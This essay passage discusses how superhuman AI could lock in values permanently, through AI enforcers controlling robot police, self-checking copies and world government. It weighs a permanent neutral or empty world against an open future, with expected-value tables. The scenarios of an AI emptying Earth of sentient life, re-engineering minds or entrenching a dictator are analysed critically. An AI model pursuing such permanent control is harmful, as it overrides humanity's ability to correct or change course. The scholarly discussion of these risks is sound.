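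Lock-in means fixing a feature of the world for so long that later generations cannot change it. Nobody has come close to achieving it so far, because empires fall, churches split and children disagree with their parents. Some researchers think superhuman AI could remove the causes of such change, which would be necessary to end suffering permanently.

### How an AI could keep a rule in force

*AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, makes the most detailed case that AI could keep a constitution in force indefinitely. MacAskill summarises it in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). Suppose one country, company or alliance dominates the world and wants to make a constitution permanent. It trains an AI to enforce that constitution, gives it control of the robots that serve as police and soldiers, and stores copies of it in many places. The AIs that do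 the daily work may change as they learn, so the original copy periodically checks that they still have the right goals. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton and ask them what they meant.

Storing the original without errors is the easy part. Suppose any stored bit has a chance of 1.5 in 100 billion of flipping on a given day. The operators keep five copies of each bit and reset all five to the majority value once a day, so an error lasts only if at least three copies flip on the same day. For a file of a million gigabytes, the chance of even one lasting error in a billion years is then about 1 in 10,000. (With three copies of each bit there would be about two million errors.)

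Past rulers found it harder to make their regimes last because they died and couldn't choose what their successors believed. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind to a computer in the 1950s and filling the government, the police and the army with copies of himself. A ruler could also design citizens who sincerely approved of the regime, so there would be no need to spy on them. Inventions, natural disasters and foreign rivals have also brought down many governments. But a civilisation that had already invented nearly everything would face few surprises, and a world government would have no foreign rivals.

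None of this has to be in place at the start. A government that can secure its power for 10 years might use them to secure the next 20, and those 20 to secure the next 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Seventeen such periods, each twice as long as the last, would total more than a million years. If the government had a 5% chance of failing in each period, it would have about a 42% chance of surviving all of them. This makes the large assumption that a period of 600,000 years is no riskier than one of 10.

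### Doubts about lock-in

*On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), which discusses a book by MacAskill, calls three of his claims contentious: that society is fairly easy to change now, that people can shape its future values, and that flexible periods tend to give way to rigid ones. Holden Karnofsky lists lock-in as a weak point in his own case that this may be the most important century in history. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, he describes his main discussion of it as "pretty hand-wavy".

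MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, which is wildly unpredictable while it spins, though the ball always settles in one slot. He uses the comparison to answer people who expect history to keep changing, but it shows only that change can stop. A wheel slows down because of friction, and the dispute is over whether AI would have the same effect on history.

The hardest technical problem is that an enforcer must learn new things to apply its rules to situations the founders never imagined. Learning can change people's values, and it may change an AI system's values too. The original copy can check for drift, but after a million years it would know almost nothing about the world it was judging. Someone would have to teach it first, and the teaching might change it. The enforcer could forbid its AIs to think about anything resembling philosophy, but then they would never discover a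 mistake in the founders' philosophy.

MacAskill thinks some powerful people will probably want lock-in if it is possible, since rulers have so often tried to entrench themselves. He estimates that events this century will reduce the variance in how good the long-term future might be by about a third, and he attributes most of that reduction to causes other than human extinction or AI taking control. The estimate is a personal judgement, and he says he isn't confident that the events he has in mind will happen.

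### Would either zero stay at zero?

MacAskill thinks that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, another species would more likely than not build a civilisation in the hundreds of millions of years before Earth becomes uninhabitable. But mammals already suffer, so to end suffering by emptying the world, an AI would have to remove every creature that can feel, which might include insects.

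If only plants and microbes were left, animals would have to evolve again from much simpler life. That took roughly three billion years the first time, which is longer than Earth will remain habitable. But much of that time went into evolving complex cells, which the surviving plants would already have, so nobody can rule out suffering evolving again. Sterilising the planet wouldn't guarantee a permanent end to suffering either. MacAskill thinks there is about a 50% chance that aliens will eventually settle our part of the universe if nobody from Earth does.

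An empty world would therefore need a very reliable guardian. For an AI to have a 90% chance of keeping Earth empty for 500 million years, its risk of failing in any one year would have to be below about one in five billion. To keep out aliens as well, it might need weapons and bases far beyond Earth.

If the inhabitants of a neutral world reproduce biologically, mutations will sometimes bring back pleasure and pain. Since feelings help animals survive, the mutants might well have more children than everyone else. The AI would have to examine each new mind and correct any that felt bad.

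To keep the world neutral, an AI would have to correct minds that felt good as well as minds that suffered. Hardly anyone would want this, though some might accept it as a precaution, reasoning that a mind capable of joy may also be capable of pain. But a neutral world could more easily come about by neglect. An AI whose only goal was to prevent suffering might find that minds without good or bad feelings needed the fewest resources to build, and it would have no reason to build happier ones.

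A neutral world could be more stable than a cruel one. People under a cruel regime have a reason to rebel, but a neutral world's inhabitants wouldn't be unhappy, and their designers could have made them approve of their condition.

### The good lives that never happen

Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that threatens to end intelligent life originating on Earth or, in words that Sotala and Gloor quote, to "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". One of his categories is permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never develops the technology it could have had. A neutral world run by superhuman AI might have all that technology, so it would better fit his category of flawed realisation, in which a civilisation reaches technological maturity but is badly and permanently flawed.

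On the total view, the loss would be enormous. Sotala and Gloor cite estimates that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds and that humanity might eventually settle tens of millions of galaxies. If all those minds were neutral, none of them would have the happiness they could have had.

For someone who counts only people now alive, the loss is much smaller but still considerable, because the extra centuries of life that superhuman medicine might give those people would be neutral instead of good. Someone who thinks happiness matters only when it reduces suffering would see no loss in either case, as long as the neutral state really was neutral and permanent.

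### The end of moral learning

As late as the 1980s, many surgeons operated on newborn babies with little or no anaesthetic, partly because they doubted that babies could feel pain. Suppose that in 1970 a world government had drawn up a permanent list of the beings that can suffer and had left babies off it. It would have announced the end of suffering while surgeons were still operating on babies who could feel pain.

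Even people who care only about suffering have a reason to keep moral and scientific learning going. The founders of a neutral world might wrongly decide that the software running its factories felt nothing. If inquiry had ended, nobody would look for the mistake, and the software could suffer for millions of years.

MacAskill recalls the physicist Max Planck's suggestion that science usually advances because older scientists die and younger ones have better ideas. He thinks moral progress may work similarly. If so, parents who could choose their children's moral views might stop it, and so might rulers who never died. The second danger also applies to the rescue version of the argument for superhuman AI, since a cure for ageing would keep powerful people alive too.

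A constitution could include a procedure for revising itself, as most constitutions do. MacAskill allows for this when he discusses values that include rules for how they should change. But an AI that would change its definition of suffering in response to a good argument might also be persuaded by a clever but bad one.

### Keeping the choice open

An irreversible step is more dangerous when nobody is sure which moral view is right. *Unpicking Extinction* surveys opinions about the end of humanity and concludes that people should by default delay it, because extinction is irreversible and delay preserves option value, the value of being able to choose later, when you know more.

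With the same figures as before, the present world is worth 60 in each period if happiness and suffering count equally, and −20 if suffering counts three times as much. Someone who is 80% sure of the threefold weight would expect the world to be worth

0.8 × (−20) + 0.2 × 60 = −4

in each period, so if she had to choose today, she would choose a permanent zero. But if she could first find out which view was right, she would choose zero only if it was the threefold weight. Her expected value would then be 0.2 × 60 = 12 in each later period. Waiting would cost her 4 for every period it took, which is very little if the future is long.

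Besides the disputed comparison between moral theories, this calculation assumes that more thought will give her the answer and that nobody takes the choice away from her while she is thinking. Suppose that waiting might let someone lock in a world with 400 units of suffering and no happiness. She would value that world at

0.8 × (−1,200) + 0.2 × (−400) = −1,040,

and a risk of about 1.1% of ending up there would cancel everything she hoped to gain by waiting.

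*Unpicking Extinction* also acknowledges it is unclear how much option value is worth. It adds that humanity may be unable to avoid some catastrophes without inventing dangerous technology, perhaps including AI, so keeping the future open could itself require taking risks.

An AI guarding an empty world could preserve part of the choice by storing DNA and instructions for restarting life, but that wouldn't bring back anyone who had died. No living person could decide when to use the instructions, so the AI would need a rule, and the people who wrote that rule might have been wrong about happiness.

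### Where is zero?

A neutral state also depends on someone knowing what counts as neutral. Thornley's *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology* describes several ways philosophers define a neutral life. Some compare the life with never existing. John Broome compares it with a life spent constantly at a neutral level of well-being, and others with a life that contains nothing good or bad for the person living it.

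An AI might define zero correctly and still measure people's feelings slightly wrong. Suppose ten billion people live at a level that the AI measures as zero but is really −0.1. On the total view, each generation then adds up to −1 billion, as bad as ten million lives at −100. After a thousand generations the total is −1 trillion, and it keeps falling for as long as the state lasts.

People could easily mistake a slightly bad state for a neutral one. In a passage that Sotala and Gloor quote, Gloor lists minor discomforts such as tight shoes, itches, boredom and longing for better times. A moment that most people would call neutral might contain several of these. Someone who shares Gloor's view would call that moment slightly bad, and a world made of such moments would never be free of suffering.

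Even if the AI measures everyone's welfare perfectly, it could still be wrong about which lives make the world better. On some theories, adding a life improves the world only if that life's welfare is above a critical level, which may be higher than neutral. Thornley compares one life at welfare level 5 with three lives at 2. If the critical level is 0, the three lives are worth 6 in total and the single life is worth 5. If it is 4, each life is worth its welfare minus 4, so the three lives are worth −6 in total and the single life is worth 1.

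Broome doubts that there is one exact critical level. He thinks that, within a range of levels, it is indeterminate whether an extra life makes the world better. Thornley prefers to say that adding a life in this range makes the world neither better nor worse, but doesn't leave it equally good either. The table adds ten exactly neutral lives to his two examples and uses an illustrative range from −2 to 4.

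| Population | Value if the critical level is 0 | Value if it is 4 | Compared with an empty world, on a range from −2 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One life at 5 | 5 | 1 | Better |
| Three lives at 2 | 6 | −6 | Neither better, worse nor equal |
| Ten lives at 0 | 0 | −40 | Neither better, worse nor equal |

The populated neutral world and the empty world are equally good only if the critical level is exactly zero. If it is 4, then even though nobody in the populated world suffers, that world gets worse with every generation.

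Thornley objects that on views with a critical range, lives with nothing good or bad in them can "swallow up" the goodness or badness of other lives. With the range in the table, a world that contains only one wonderful life at 100 is better than an empty one, but it is no longer better once 25 neutral lives are added. A world that contains only one life of torment at −100 is worse than an empty one, but it is no longer worse once 50 neutral lives are added, even though the victim suffers exactly as before. A populated neutral world could therefore contain a few torture chambers and still not be worse than an empty one, which is a good reason to reject the theory.

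Thornley proposes instead that the exchange rate between good and bad things is imprecise. There may be no exact amount of pleasure that makes up for a given headache. On this view, a life with nothing good or bad in it is simply neutral, but a life in which large joys and pains seem to cancel out may not be. Anyone who wanted a neutral world would then do better to remove all good and bad feelings than to try to balance them.

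People who see no value in happiness still have a practical reason to aim well above zero. If an AI's measurements can be wrong by 5 points, a world it sets to 0 might be at −5, while one it sets to 50 would be at 45 or higher. Only an empty world avoids this risk of undetected suffering, and only if the AI guarding it feels nothing.

### What a permanent zero prevents

The best reply to all of this is that a permanent zero would prevent the worst futures along with the best. Many people think some fates are worse than death. Sotala and Gloor cite research on seriously ill hospital patients, most of whom rated incontinence, needing a feeding tube or being unable to get out of bed as worse than dying. Sotala and Gloor argue that a civilisation could likewise meet a fate worse than extinction, in which the world is locked into conditions so bad that, counting everyone who will ever live, more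 people have mostly unhappy lives than mostly happy ones.

The methods that could make a happy world last would work just as well for a cruel one. MacAskill thinks the people most likely to become world dictators are also more likely than average to be sadists or psychopaths, and that they might torture their enemies for entertainment. Such a dictator might never lose power if he had copies of himself as police and no rivals abroad.

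People who are never born would not be there to miss the happiness that a permanent zero prevents, which is a persuasive reason, at least on a person-affecting view, to think they lose nothing. The argument is weaker for a populated neutral world, because its inhabitants exist and, like Nagel's brain-damaged man, could be missing a great deal without minding.

Whether an open future is better than a permanent zero depends on the odds. Suppose an open future has a 50% chance of a world worth +100, all of it happiness, a 10% chance of a world worth −400, all of it suffering, and a 40% chance of ending at zero. On the total view, the open future is worth 50 − 40 = 10, slightly better than a permanent zero. If suffering counts three times as much as happiness, it is worth 50 − 120 = −70. The open future is better only if suffering has less than 1.25 times the weight of happiness. People in one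 of Caviola's experiments gave suffering a weight of only about 1.5, and even that would make a permanent zero better.

Fairly small changes in the guesses can reverse the result.

| The open future | Total view | Threefold weight |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 10 | −70 |
| The bad outcome has a 4% chance instead of 10% | 34 | 2 |
| The good outcome is worth 300 instead of 100 | 110 | 30 |
| The bad outcome is worth −1,000 instead of −400 | −50 | −250 |

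Nobody knows the real figures. If Pearce is right that future happiness could far exceed anything people feel today, the good outcome may be worth much more than 100. But technology that can make people much happier can probably also make them suffer more than anyone does today. For someone who counts only suffering, a secure zero is better than any risk of suffering.

These sums hold only if the empty world stays empty, which is not certain if it is unguarded. If aliens have a 50% chance of settling it, and their future has the same odds as ours, the empty world has an expected value of 5 on the total view and −35 with the threefold weight. Emptying the world to escape the −70 expected with that weight would then avoid only half of it.

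### Ruling out only the worst

Both sides might do better with a narrower lock-in that forbids only extreme suffering. If the ban cut the chance of the bad outcome from 10% to 1%, the open future would be worth 46 on the total view and 38 with the threefold weight, so both sides would prefer it to zero. If enforcing the ban also cut the chance of the good outcome from 50% to 40%, the open future would still be worth 36 and 28.

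Sotala and Gloor recommend looking for measures of this general kind, which reduce the risk of vast suffering without making extinction more likely, because people with very different values can support them. The ban wouldn't necessarily need a world government. MacAskill describes treaties in which rival countries build all their police and military AIs to obey the agreement and can inspect each other's systems to check that they do.

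The ban could also be temporary at first. Countries could agree to a 50-year ban and then decide whether to renew it. Forethought's *Better Futures* lists "explicitly temporary commitments" among ways of keeping options open. Such ideas are at an early stage, and Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) warns that the actions it suggests "aren't deeply vetted".

An expiry date may not be enough to keep the ban narrow. To stop people torturing simulated minds, inspectors would have to be able to look inside every large computer, and they could use that power for other purposes. They might also be the ones who decide whether inspections are still needed. MacAskill worries that a world that at first commits only to some minimal moral norms might move step by step towards a much fuller lock-in.

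The line would also be hard to draw. A rule against any experience below −50 would allow a trillion minds to live at −49. It would also forbid some things people choose, such as giving birth without pain relief, unless it made an exception for consent. With that exception, a company could design workers who consented to anything. The exception might have to cover only people whose wishes nobody had designed, and this limit would become harder to apply as parents gained more control over their children's minds.

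The ban could also overlook some minds. Governments could reduce this risk by making it easy to add new kinds of being to the protected list and hard to remove them. They would then sometimes protect machines that felt nothing, which would waste computing power but hurt nobody. A worse problem is that people could pressure an AI devoted to preventing suffering by threatening to cause it. Its designers could have it refuse to give in, but somebody might still carry out a threat.

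A mistaken ban on extreme suffering would be easier to live with than a mistaken neutral state. If the ban were too strict, people would lose some experiences that few of them wanted, and they could still notice the loss and argue for changing the rule. People in a neutral world would never have been happy, so they might not understand what they were missing.
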